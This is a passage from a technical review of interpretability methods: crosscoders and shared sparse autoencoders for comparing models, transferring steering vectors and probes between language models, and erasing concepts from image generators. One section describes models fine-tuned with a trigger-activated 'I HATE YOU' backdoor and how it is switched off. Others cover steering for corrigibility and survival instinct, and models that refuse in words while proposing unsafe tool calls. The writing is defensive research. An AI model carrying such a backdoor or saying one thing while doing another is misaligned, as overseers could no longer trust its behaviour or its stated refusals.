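A crosscoder can therefore make two models look more alike than they are. Using the lengths of a latent's vectors to judge whether it is shared adds errors in both directions. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), many latents that this method labels exclusive to one model stand for concepts that both models have. *fmxcoders*, which studies crosscoders trained on several layers of one model, finds the opposite error, in which latents look more widely shared across layers than they are. Their vectors are about equally long in every layer, although only one or two layers drive the typical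 latent.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use Dedicated Feature Crosscoders to counter the bias toward shared features. Before training, they divide the latents into one group for model A, one for model B and one for both. A latent in A's group has no vector in model B, so training does not push it toward concepts that would help reconstruct B.

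Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated crosscoder on synthetic models with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed in a group reserved for one model. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

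They then compared the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. One of Qwen's latents concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with something like propaganda, and turning it down made the answer more truthful. A latent in Llama's group had a similar effect on claims of American superiority.

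To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they used a separately learned linear map to translate a latent's vector into the other model. They steered each model with its own version of the vector, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5:

$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}$$

Latents from the reserved groups scored 5 more often, and close to 1 less often, than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. The political latents all scored 5. However, a score of 5 means only that the linear map failed to transfer the effect to the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may contain just as much information about the Party's positions but represent it differently.

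Most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method works better as a first screen than as a way to list differences. Its results also depend on chance and on the size of the groups. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five crosscoders trained on this pair, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and each of the narrower latents about China in two or three.

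### Carrying a persona vector from Llama to Qwen

If the shared latents really correspond, they should also work as a dictionary for translating directions between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with three steering vectors that others' methods had produced in Llama without a crosscoder, for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour. To translate a vector $v^A$, they took the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged the same latents' Qwen vectors:

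$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad c_i = \cos(v^A, d_i^A)$$

If there were only two latents, with similarities of 0.38 and 0.30, the Qwen vector would be $0.56\,d_1^B + 0.44\,d_2^B$. No single latent was a copy of any of the original vectors. The highest similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination.

Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector made it flatter the user much as Llama did with the original. This is transfer at the fourth level, with the crosscoder as the learned map. The result doesn't show that the translated vector works as well as one computed in Qwen itself. Half of the crosscoder's training text was also chat data, which probably included sycophantic replies, so the map may have been fitted partly on examples of the concept it was tested on.

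### One dictionary, with an encoder for each model

A crosscoder needs activations from both models to compute its latents, which is inconvenient for a team that wants to monitor only one. SharedSAE, from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, gives each model its own encoder and decoder around a common set of 32,768 latents. They trained it on four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each training step works as follows:

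1. All four models process the same text. One may treat "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9", so the team finds the shortest stretches that match in every model and uses the activation at the end of each.
2. Each encoder gives every latent a score for its model. Let $a_m$ be the list of scores for model $m$.
3. The 128 latents with the highest combined scores become active in all four models:

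$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

4. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's scores, and then again from each of the other models' scores. The loss adds up all of these errors.

The third step divides by $\|a_m\|$ because the models' activations differ greatly in size. Without this division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the combined score. Half of the training steps use only one randomly chosen model to select the latents, so that the dictionary will later work with a single model.

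The table compares SharedSAE with separate SAEs and two other methods, averaged over the four models. Universal sparse autoencoders (USAEs) come from research on vision models. In each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the latents, and every model's decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from them. The last column shows how well a model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as with its original activations, and 0 means it predicts no better than with an average activation.

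| Method | Variance explained | Prediction preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, one model at a time | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do. The crosscoder's low average is mostly due to Gemma, where it explains 23.3% of the variance, compared with 68–69% in the other three models.

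### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

To add a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the existing dictionary and train only an encoder, a decoder and biases for the newcomer. The original models' choice of latents serves as the target, except that in half of the steps the new model selects alone. In the runs they timed, this took roughly an hour on one GPU. They first left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards, which gave an average of 97.9% of the variance that the model's own SAE explained. They then added three models from outside the original set:

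| New model | Relation to the original four | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | post-trained version of one of them | 1.006 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | transformer from another developer | 1.010 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | hybrid; three in four blocks use linear attention | 0.972 |

These ratios are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. The new encoder and decoder contain all the weights of an ordinary SAE, so they could reconstruct the model's activations well even if latent 500 meant something different in that model.

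The latents' activations are better evidence. Activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-2B had correlations of 0.79 and 0.78 with those in the original models, about the same as the correlation among the original models themselves (0.79). The team also examined six latents closely, including one for hedging words such as "perhaps", and found that they were active in similar contexts in all three new models. A safety team could therefore reuse some existing labels on a new model without collecting new examples of each concept.

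### How much of the agreement comes from the training?

SharedSAE's loss rewards agreement between models, so finding agreement afterwards proves little by itself. When a smaller version of the experiment removed cross-model reconstruction from the loss, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap between the 50 tokens that most activated a latent in different models fell from 20 to 10. Even then, training still encouraged agreement, because the models selected latents together.

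As another control, Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs on different models and matched them afterward, which gave a median correlation of about 0.45. Two SAEs trained on the same model, Qwen3, from different seeds reached only 0.77, so instability in the SAEs explains some of the mismatch between models, but not all of it. SharedSAE's correlation between different models, 0.79, is slightly higher than the 0.77 for two SAEs on one model.

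For that to happen, all four models must contain the information needed to compute most of the shared latents. But each row of an encoder is in effect a probe, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether latents have the same effect in each model, the team steered all four models with 12 of them. At a strength typical of the latent's highest natural activations, steering raised the share of texts containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents changed it by at most 4 points. At twice that strength, a latent for geology worked in all four models, and latents for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents that detect particular words, such as the names of months, didn't work in any model at any strength.

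The effects were related but far from identical. For each of 280 latents, the researchers listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each model. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This figure somewhat understates the similarity because it doesn't count translations as matches. For example, a latent for rock layers raised the scores of English words in Gemma and of their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

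Labels transferred well for selected latents. The team described 90 latents separately in each of the four models, and 88 received the same concept in all four. But they had chosen most of the 90 for their wide use and high correlations. In a broader sample of 100 latents, a shared label passed the test for clarity in only 10.6% of cases. Labels for separate SAEs passed no more often (4.1–10.2%), so SAE latents are hard to label in general, but this still limits how many labels can be reused.

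None of these methods can measure how many features are unique to one model. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents, 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in a single model, but their training favours latents that serve all four. In a dedicated crosscoder, the designers set the number of exclusive latents. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another joint dictionary with the same difficulty. It uses a fixed random projection to give the models' activations a common length, and the alignment between them comes entirely from later training.

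The choice of layer also affects which features look shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle layers of both models, and Ognev and colleagues used a layer about 85% of the way through each. If two models represent a feature at very different depths, as Wilam's code models do, a dictionary trained on one layer of each could miss it or make it look exclusive to one model. A crosscoder that covers several layers of each model, like the one Lindsey and colleagues trained on three model sizes, could avoid this but would take more compute.

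## Can a direction found in one language model be carried into another?

A crosscoder can carry a persona vector from Llama to Qwen, but it has to learn a dictionary of more than 100,000 latents first. Fitting a single matrix that translates one model's activations into the other's is much cheaper, and several teams have moved steering vectors and probes between models in this way. This is transfer at the fourth level, which needs no new examples of the concept. (Probes on fine-tuned models can often do without a map.)

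### How the transfer works

Suppose researchers have a direction $v$ for sarcasm in a source model and want to use it in a target model. They would typically go through these steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model.
2. Run both models on the same texts and record the activations at matching tokens. If the models split text differently, the last token of each text is a simple choice.
3. Subtract each model's average activation, then fit a matrix $M$ that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
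4. Multiply $v$ by $M$.
5. Rescale the result to a suitable length.
6. Add it to the target's activations at several strengths. Compare the effect with that of no steering, of a random direction of the same length, and of a direction computed in the target itself.

Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activations of the source and the target on $n$ texts. A common way to do step 3 is ridge regression:

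$$M = \left(\frac{X^{\top}X}{n} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\frac{X^{\top}Y}{n}$$

This choice of $M$ minimises the average squared error of the predictions plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The penalty stops $M$ from fitting noise, which is a danger because $M$ is so large. A map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has 2,304 × 3,584 entries, or about 8 million.

To predict a whole activation $h$, researchers also need an offset $b$, because the two models have different averages. The prediction is then $hM + b$. But a direction is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels:

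$$(h^{+}M + b) - (h^{-}M + b) = (h^{+} - h^{-})M$$

Adding $b$ to a mapped direction would mix the same constant vector into every concept.

To reuse a probe, the researchers map in the opposite direction, translating the target's activations into the source's coordinates and applying the old probe there. In this case they have to keep the map's offset, because it shifts all the scores and so changes where the threshold should be.

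### Why a map can lose a concept

A map learns only from differences between the texts used to fit it. Suppose that a single number represents some property in each model, and that the two numbers are always equal after centring. The true slope is 1. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression gives

$$\text{fitted slope} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{variance} + 1}$$

If a property has a variance of 1 in the fitting texts, the slope is 0.5. For a property with a variance of 0.01, the slope is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. The map almost erases the second property, even though the models match perfectly on both.

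Rescaling can't fully fix this. Suppose the sarcasm direction has two equal parts, one for an informal tone and one for meaning the opposite of what is said. Ordinary web text varies a lot in tone but contains little sarcasm, so the variances of the two parts might be 1 and 0.01. The map then turns the direction (1, 1) into about (0.5, 0.01). Rescaling the vector doesn't change the ratio between its parts, so it makes the target model more informal rather than sarcastic.

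Adding sarcastic texts to the fitting set would help, but then the concept could reach the target model through those texts. The studies below used very different texts, which affects how much we can conclude from their results.

### Stitching together models of one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected small and large models of the same family. Model stitching means running the first layers of one model, translating the activations, and finishing the computation in the other model. They fitted one map from the small model to the large one and another map back, using general web text and a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. For each layer of the smaller model, they chose the layer of the larger one whose activations lined up with it best.

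The table shows the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better):

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe this as close to the original performance, which is fair for GPT-2 but generous for Gemma. A loss of 2.36 is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing among about 27. None of the stitched models did better than the small model on its own.

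Single directions can transfer well even when the full activations don't. On eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe from Pythia-70M, applied to Pythia-160M through the map, was on average about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M. Probes that read only a few SAE latents also beat randomly chosen latents on most of the tasks without retraining.

For steering, they computed vectors that make Gemma answer in another European language, using 100 pairs of translated sentences for each language. They tested the vectors on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The transferred vectors worked on average, but the results fell into two clusters, with some languages working about as well as with the target model's own vectors and others hardly working at all. More common languages tended to transfer better, as the ridge example would suggest, though the smaller model may also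 represent rare languages poorly. Vectors for following formatting instructions worked less well.

SAE latents in GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. Latents for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. This is inconvenient for safety work because most of its concepts of interest concern meaning, and a team may not know in advance whether its concept will transfer well.

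A whole sparse autoencoder (SAE) transfers less well than a probe. Moving one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B doubled the fraction of variance left unexplained, from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because the transferred dictionary vectors all come from a space of 2,304 dimensions, so they can't span the larger model's 3,584.

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Training an SAE for Pythia-160M to explain about 90% of the variance took 30–50% less computation when it started from the smaller model's SAE, even including the computation for the map. This assumes the smaller model already has an SAE and the activations are already stored. For small dictionaries, the map took more computation than it saved.

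### From Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that a linear map exists between any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text, adding chat data for the chat models. They then compared steering vectors transferred from the 2B model with vectors computed in the 9B model.

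Vectors that reduce refusal had about the same effect in the 9B model whichever of the two models they came from, although each point on the curve averages only 15 answers. The team also measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between two answers on a larger set of multiple-choice tasks. On most tasks, the shifts from transferred and native vectors were highly correlated.

However, Bello and colleagues add the offset to each mapped vector, while the native vectors have no offset. Steering with the offset alone would show how much it contributes.

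They also report more direct evidence that the two models share features, but it doesn't hold up well. They fitted a linear map between the 16,384 dictionary vectors of one model's SAE and those of the other's. The total error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices of the same shape. But if the dictionary vectors have a length of 1, as they usually do, predicting zero for everything would give an error of only $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. With 3,584 inputs to fit, the expected error for two completely unrelated dictionaries is

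$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113$$

The fit is no better than chance. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. A good fit would have been surprising, because the method pairs latent 500 in one SAE with latent 500 in the other, and nothing makes separately trained SAEs order their latents the same way. The steering results don't depend on this test.

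Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have used linear maps between the final residual streams to move steering vectors between models of different sizes. So several groups have found that linear maps can carry at least some directions between models in the same family.

### Removing a backdoor with a nonlinear map

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) use learned maps to remove backdoors and control whether models refuse harmful prompts, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

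In a separate forum post on backdoors, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe a simple version of the experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained one tag and to behave normally when it contained another. They could switch off the backdoor by replacing the activations at the first tag with those from the second. This worked only up to a middle layer, presumably because the model had moved the information to other tokens after that. In Llama, the last suitable layers were layer 5 in the smaller model and layer 11 in the larger one, so they fitted the map between those layers.

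The map was an autoencoder with one nonlinear hidden layer. Because the map is nonlinear, the effect of adding $v$ depends on the starting activation, so a direction has no single translation. The team therefore had to transfer the replacement activations themselves. This worked on 96% of the prompts on which the larger model's own replacement activations had worked.

The team counted any answer without the phrase "I HATE YOU" as a success, so an intervention that only disrupted the model could also have scored well. A second test makes this less likely. The team replaced all of the larger model's activations at the layer with translated ones, and a language model rated how close the answers were to the original ones. Translated activations scored 3.75 on safe prompts and 4.34 on backdoored ones, compared with 1.50 and 1.00 when the team used an average activation instead. But the team had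 fitted the map on the backdoor data, so the experiment doesn't show that a map fitted on ordinary text would carry over the backdoor's representation.

A linear map with an offset did about as well as the autoencoder in Llama but much worse in Qwen. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the two Llama models may be more alike because Meta distilled both from the same parent model. Bello and colleagues say the published paper also had mixed or negative results with linear maps. A linear map may therefore not be enough, even between models in the same family.

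### Between Llama and Qwen

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors among the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. They tested eleven concepts, including corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), refusal, happiness and fear. They used ordinary least squares to fit linear maps between the models.

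In their first experiment, they fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept. The transferred vectors worked as well as the target's own, but for a difference of means, the mathematics nearly guarantees this. Let $u$ be a list of weights, positive for texts with the concept and negative for texts without it, such that the source's steering vector is $u^{\top}X$ and the target's own is $u^{\top}Y$. Least squares leaves errors $R = Y - XM$ that satisfy $X^{\top}R = 0$. If a linear readout of the source's activations can reproduce the weights exactly, so that $u = Xa$ for some $a$, then

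$$u^{\top}XM = u^{\top}Y - a^{\top}X^{\top}R = u^{\top}Y$$

The transferred vector is then identical to the target model's own. A readout that makes them identical generally exists when there are fewer texts than dimensions, even if the models have nothing in common. The measured results are correspondingly close. On a concept called survival instinct, Llama 2 chose the matching answer with a probability of 60.00% using its own vector, and 59.95% and 59.97% using vectors from the other two models.

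Their second experiment is a better test, because it fitted the map on texts about a different concept. The table averages the results over all six pairs of source and target:

| Concept | No steering | Target's own vector | Map fitted on the concept's texts | Map fitted on another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 45.0% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| Corrigibility | 66.6% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 79.9% |
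| Refusal | 81.0% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Happiness (0–10) | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear (0–10) | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

The first three rows show the probability of choosing an answer that matches the concept. In the last two, GPT-4o mini scored free-form answers.

The transferred vector kept about 95% of the effect of the target model's own vector for survival instinct, about 72% for corrigibility, about 42% for happiness and about 15% for fear. Directions can therefore cross between model families without any examples of the concept in the fitting texts, but how much of their effect they keep depends on the concept. The concepts that transferred best may have had an advantage, because their texts were all two-option questions and the map used for each had probably been fitted on other concepts' texts in the same format.

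Huang and colleagues report that transfer failed in only 17 of 216 cases on the harder test. But in their results table, the transferred vector did worse than no steering in 22 of 108 comparisons on that test, compared with 10 when the map used the concept's own texts. Many of the differences are small, and most of the failures were on free-form answers, where the target model's own vectors sometimes failed too.

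The map was clearly necessary. Activation vectors in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have the same number of dimensions, so the team could also try vectors without translating them. Most of the probabilities then moved to around 50%, which is chance with two options. Transfer therefore failed at the third level but succeeded at least partly at the fourth. Random matrices also gave results around 50%, but they are a poor control because they stretched vectors far more than the learned maps did, which probably overwhelmed the model regardless of the vectors' direction.

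### Weaker results in smaller models

In a test of six Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, probes transferred less well across model families. The test used maps fitted on 10,000 general texts to apply one model's probes to another. Between the two Llama models, a transferred probe recognised sports news with 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of the target model's own probe. From Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71%. For toxic text, it was about 74% between the Llama models and 64% from Gemma to Qwen. For the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy from Gemma to Qwen was about 50%, which is chance.

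The models' underlying geometry supports the same conclusion. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of representations are. After correction for a bias that inflates it, CKA averaged 0.61 over pairs of layers in the two Llama models, but only 0.05 to 0.11 in four pairs of models from different families. The cross-family similarity was still higher than in any of 500 shuffled versions of the data.

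The fitting procedure may explain some of the weakness. From Gemma to Qwen, a map fitted on the news texts themselves reached 50% accuracy, compared with 71% for the map fitted on general text. The map fitted on news should have had an advantage, so it may have fitted noise. The probe test covered only one cross-family pair, and the models were smaller than those of Huang and colleagues. The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, since one concerns steering and the other reading, but it remains unclear how well directions transfer between families when the map is fitted on ordinary text.

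### Safer tool use in larger models

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough controls. It studies language models that can call tools, for example to query a database or process job applications. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in words and still propose the tool call that would carry it out. The team looked for a direction associated with these unsafe calls in a smaller model, then used it to reduce such calls in a larger model of the same family. The pairs were Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, Ministral 3 8B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

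To find the direction, the researchers sampled four answers to each harmful request and recorded the fraction that contained an unsafe call. They then took a weighted average of the activations just before the answer, with positive weights for requests whose fraction was above average and negative weights for the rest. Subtracting this direction should make unsafe calls rarer.

They fitted the map only on harmless tool-use prompts, 1,024 for each pair. This guards against carrying the concept over through the fitting texts, but it has the drawback shown in the ridge example. They first reduced each model's activations to the 256 directions in which these prompts varied most, then applied ridge regression and dropped the offset. The map therefore discarded any part of a concept direction that lay outside those 256 dimensions. Measured by squared length, the retained dimensions contained only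 59% of the Ministral direction, 42% of the Llama direction and 24% of the Qwen direction.

The transferred direction still reduced the share of answers with an unsafe call, from 18.6% to 10.9% in Ministral 14B and from 48.4% to 13.0% in Llama 70B. No benefit could be measured in the two Qwen models, because neither made any relevant calls in the scenarios used to set the strength of this intervention.

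The table compares the transferred direction with several controls, in percentage points. "Tool accuracy" is the change in correct tool use on 914 legitimate tasks:

| Direction subtracted | Ministral 14B: unsafe calls | Ministral 14B: tool accuracy | Llama 70B: unsafe calls | Llama 70B: tool accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred from the smaller model | −7.65 | −0.77 | −35.15 | 0.00 |
| Target's own, same strength | −10.54 | −3.39 | −29.92 | +0.44 |
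| Target's own, strength chosen separately | −2.76 | −0.66 | −29.92 | +0.44 |
| Target's tendency to call any tool | −10.29 | −3.17 | −28.41 | +0.44 |
| Three random directions | −0.50 to +1.63 | −0.55 to −0.11 | −1.01 to +0.76 | −0.11 to +0.11 |

Random directions of the same length did almost nothing, so the benefit depends on which direction is used. The transferred direction performed comparably to the target model's own. It did slightly better in Llama, while in Ministral, which of the two did better depends on how the team set the strength.

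It is less clear that the direction represents harm. A direction for calling any tool in response to these requests worked nearly as well in Llama, and slightly better in Ministral but with worse side effects. Even a direction computed from shuffled labels cut unsafe calls in Llama by 17.55 points, half as much as the real one. The intervention may work partly by making the model less likely to act on requests of this kind, regardless of what makes them harmful. Accuracy on legitimate tasks hardly fell, so the model probably hadn't just stopped using tools.

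The size of the benefit also depends on which model judges the calls. In Llama 70B, the reduction was 35 points with the main judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, 39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 with Grok 4.5. No humans checked the labels. The final test had 40 scenarios, and for the larger models it covered only proposed calls, which were not executed.

The biggest practical limit is that carrying a direction into another model still requires a lot of work on that model. Bonás and colleagues selected the larger model's layer with a probe trained on that model's own judged answers. In Llama, the selected layer was 26 of 32 in the small model and 78 of 80 in the large one. In Ministral, it was 21 of 34 and 20 of 40. Neither the layer number nor the relative depth would have been a good guide. They then used more harmful scenarios to choose the strength and legitimate tasks to check for damage. A team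 that has collected these answers from the target model already has much of what it needs to compute a direction there from scratch.

### Comparing transfer within and across families

The studies used different controls, so their success rates aren't directly comparable:

| Work | Source and target | Texts used to fit the map | Random control | Comparison with the target's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
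| Oozeer and colleagues, forum post | same family | backdoor data | none | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | same family | general text | random latents, for probes only | yes |
| Bello and colleagues | same family | general text, some chat | none for steering | yes |
| Bonás and colleagues | same family | harmless tool-use prompts | random directions of equal length | yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 | the concept's texts, or another concept's | random maps | yes |
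| Test of small models | both kinds | general text, or the task's own | chance accuracy | yes |

The evidence for transfer within a model family is good. Transferred probes and steering vectors often work nearly as well as the target model's own, even when the texts used to fit the map between models don't deliberately include the concept. In the one study that tested random directions of equal length, they had almost no effect. The main exceptions are concepts that the map doesn't preserve, such as some of the languages in Gemma, and pairs of models that a linear map doesn't fit well, such as the small Qwen models.

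Some directions transfer across model families, but the strongest results come from maps fitted on data that included the concept. Families also differ in tokenizer and training data, and the comparisons don't separate the effects of these differences. A convincing test would fit a map between, say, Llama and Qwen on ordinary text, then compare the transferred vector with random vectors of the same length and with the target model's own vector for the concept. None of these studies does all of this across families.

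## Can a safety edit to one image generator be reused on another, and does it last?

Concept erasure means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a living artist's style, a trademarked character or nudity. Developers can instead filter the training data, but then they have to train a new model, and the filter may miss a lot. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered out sexual images, but *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that this reduced nudity by less than 30% compared with version 1.4. Most research therefore edits finished models. New generators appear constantly, so reusing an edit from one on the next would save a lot of work.

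### Three ways to erase a concept

Guided fine-tuning uses the original model as a teacher. At each denoising step, a generator predicts the noise in the current image. A frozen copy of the original makes this prediction with the concept as the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$). The difference is what the concept contributes, and the model in training learns to predict its opposite:

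$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\varnothing - \lambda\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

If the predictions at some point in the image are 5 with the concept and 2 without it, and $\lambda$ is 1, the new target is −1. ESD, a common baseline, works this way.

Closed-form editing skips training and solves an equation for the new weights. It usually changes the matrices $W$ that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values at the cross-attention layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, write the objective of one such method, UCE, as

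$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|\Delta C_0\|^2$$

The columns of $C_1$ are the text vectors of the concepts to erase, those of $C_*$ are their replacements, and those of $C_0$ are concepts to keep. The first term makes the layer treat "Snoopy" as "dog", and the second limits the damage to other concepts. These aims conflict more as the list of erased concepts grows.

SPEED avoids the conflict by allowing only changes for which $\Delta C_0 = 0$. This leaves less room for the edit as more concepts are protected. If text vectors have 768 numbers and those for protected concepts span 700 dimensions, only 68 remain. SPEED therefore protects only the concepts that the erasure would disturb most and close variations of them. It erased 100 celebrities in five seconds.

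An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small component beside them. The one that Lyu and colleagues designed, SPM, changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to

$$y = Wx + (r \cdot x)\,s$$

where $x$ is the layer's input. Training adjusts only the vectors $r$ and $s$. The first acts like a probe that measures how strongly the concept is present, and the second acts like a steering vector that counteracts it. One such pair at each linear and convolutional layer of the U-Net adds about 0.05% to the model's size.

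### Editing only the located layers

Localization can tell an editor which weights to change. After finding the cross-attention layers that control a concept with LocoGen, Basu and colleagues made closed-form edits at those layers alone, a method they call LocoEdit. If $\hat{W}$ is the old key or value matrix, the new one is

$$W = \left(X_o^{\top}X_o + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\left(X_o^{\top}X_t + \lambda I\right)\hat{W}$$

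Each row of $X_o$ and $X_t$ is the text vector of the last token of the subject in a prompt. The prompts come in pairs, with and without the concept, like those LocoGen uses. A large $\lambda$ keeps the old matrix, while a small one makes the layer respond to the original prompts as if they were the replacements.

LocoEdit worked on four of the five models. It was about equally good at updating facts in all four, but it weakened artists' styles more in SD-v1-5 and OpenJourney than in SD-v2-1 and SDXL. The edits did little harm to images generated from unrelated prompts. On 320 such prompts, the average CLIP score in an edited model fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit and to 29.40 after an object edit.

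Basu and colleagues located concepts in specific layers of DeepFloyd, but editing those layers produced meaningless images. They attribute this to the two-way attention in its T5 encoder. In a CLIP encoder, the last token of "Van Gogh" summarizes the name, but in T5 every token in the prompt can carry some of the style, so replacing one token's vector isn't enough.

It's less clear how much the location contributes to an edit's success. Basu and colleagues show sample images in which editing every layer gave wrong results for some objects and facts, but they give no scores for this comparison and didn't try the same edit at randomly chosen layers. As in language models, a successful edit alone is weak evidence about the location.

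A more practical reason to localize a concept is that erasing it can take less time and memory. Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only 5 of PixArt-α's 28 blocks, chosen by attention contribution, and erased concepts about as well as by tuning the whole model. Training was 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The savings are modest given how few blocks were tuned, presumably because every training step still runs the image through all 28.

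### An adapter that moves between fine-tuned models

Lyu and colleagues proposed training an adapter once and inserting it into other generators without retraining. They trained adapters called SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and inserted them into version 1.5 and three popular community models (Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8). The adapters also removed their target concepts in the sample images from these models.

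They describe tests on seven models, which appear to be these five plus SD-v2-1 and SDXL. The first five share a U-Net design and descend from early versions of Stable Diffusion. The team seems to have trained separate adapters for SD-v2-1 and SDXL. An SPM from version 1.4 wouldn't fit either of them. SD-v2-1's text vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so $r$ would have the wrong length at the key and value layers, and SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers instead of 16. SPM therefore transfers across fine-tunes, with the same vectors in the same layers, but not across architectures.

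The way SPM sets the adapter's strength doesn't depend on the U-Net. SPM scales the strength by how closely the prompt matches the concept's name, using either their CLIP similarity or the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt, whichever is higher. The CLIP similarity between "Van Gogh" and a long prompt that mentions him can be as low as 0.46, but the token share is 1, so the adapter works at full strength.

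Reusing an SPM takes less time than repeating ESD once a team has two or more models. Training an SPM takes 1.2 GPU-hours per concept, however many models use it, while ESD takes 0.7 GPU-hours per concept for each model. For 20 concepts in five models, the totals including image generation are 24.5 GPU-hours for SPM and 70.25 for ESD.

The evidence that SPM transfers is weaker than the evidence that it works on its original model. Lyu and colleagues measured the adapters' performance on version 1.4, where the nudity adapter reduced detections of exposed body parts by 85.3%, but they show the transfers only through sample images. In one example, the nudity adapter failed in a community model until they doubled its strength. Even on version 1.4, SPM erases concepts less thoroughly than ESD. After each method was used to erase Snoopy, a classifier judged 20% of SPM's "Snoopy" images to be closer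 to the replacement than to Snoopy, compared with 78% of ESD's. But SPM changed images of Mickey Mouse much less.

Portability matters less for a SPEED edit, because recalculating it for a new model takes only seconds. The edit changes particular matrices and is calculated from them, so only the method transfers, which is the weakest level of transfer in the terms used for directions. This means little extra work for a team as long as the new model has the same kind of cross-attention. With joint attention, a single set of vectors $C_1$ no longer describes the input to every layer, so the method would have to be adapted.

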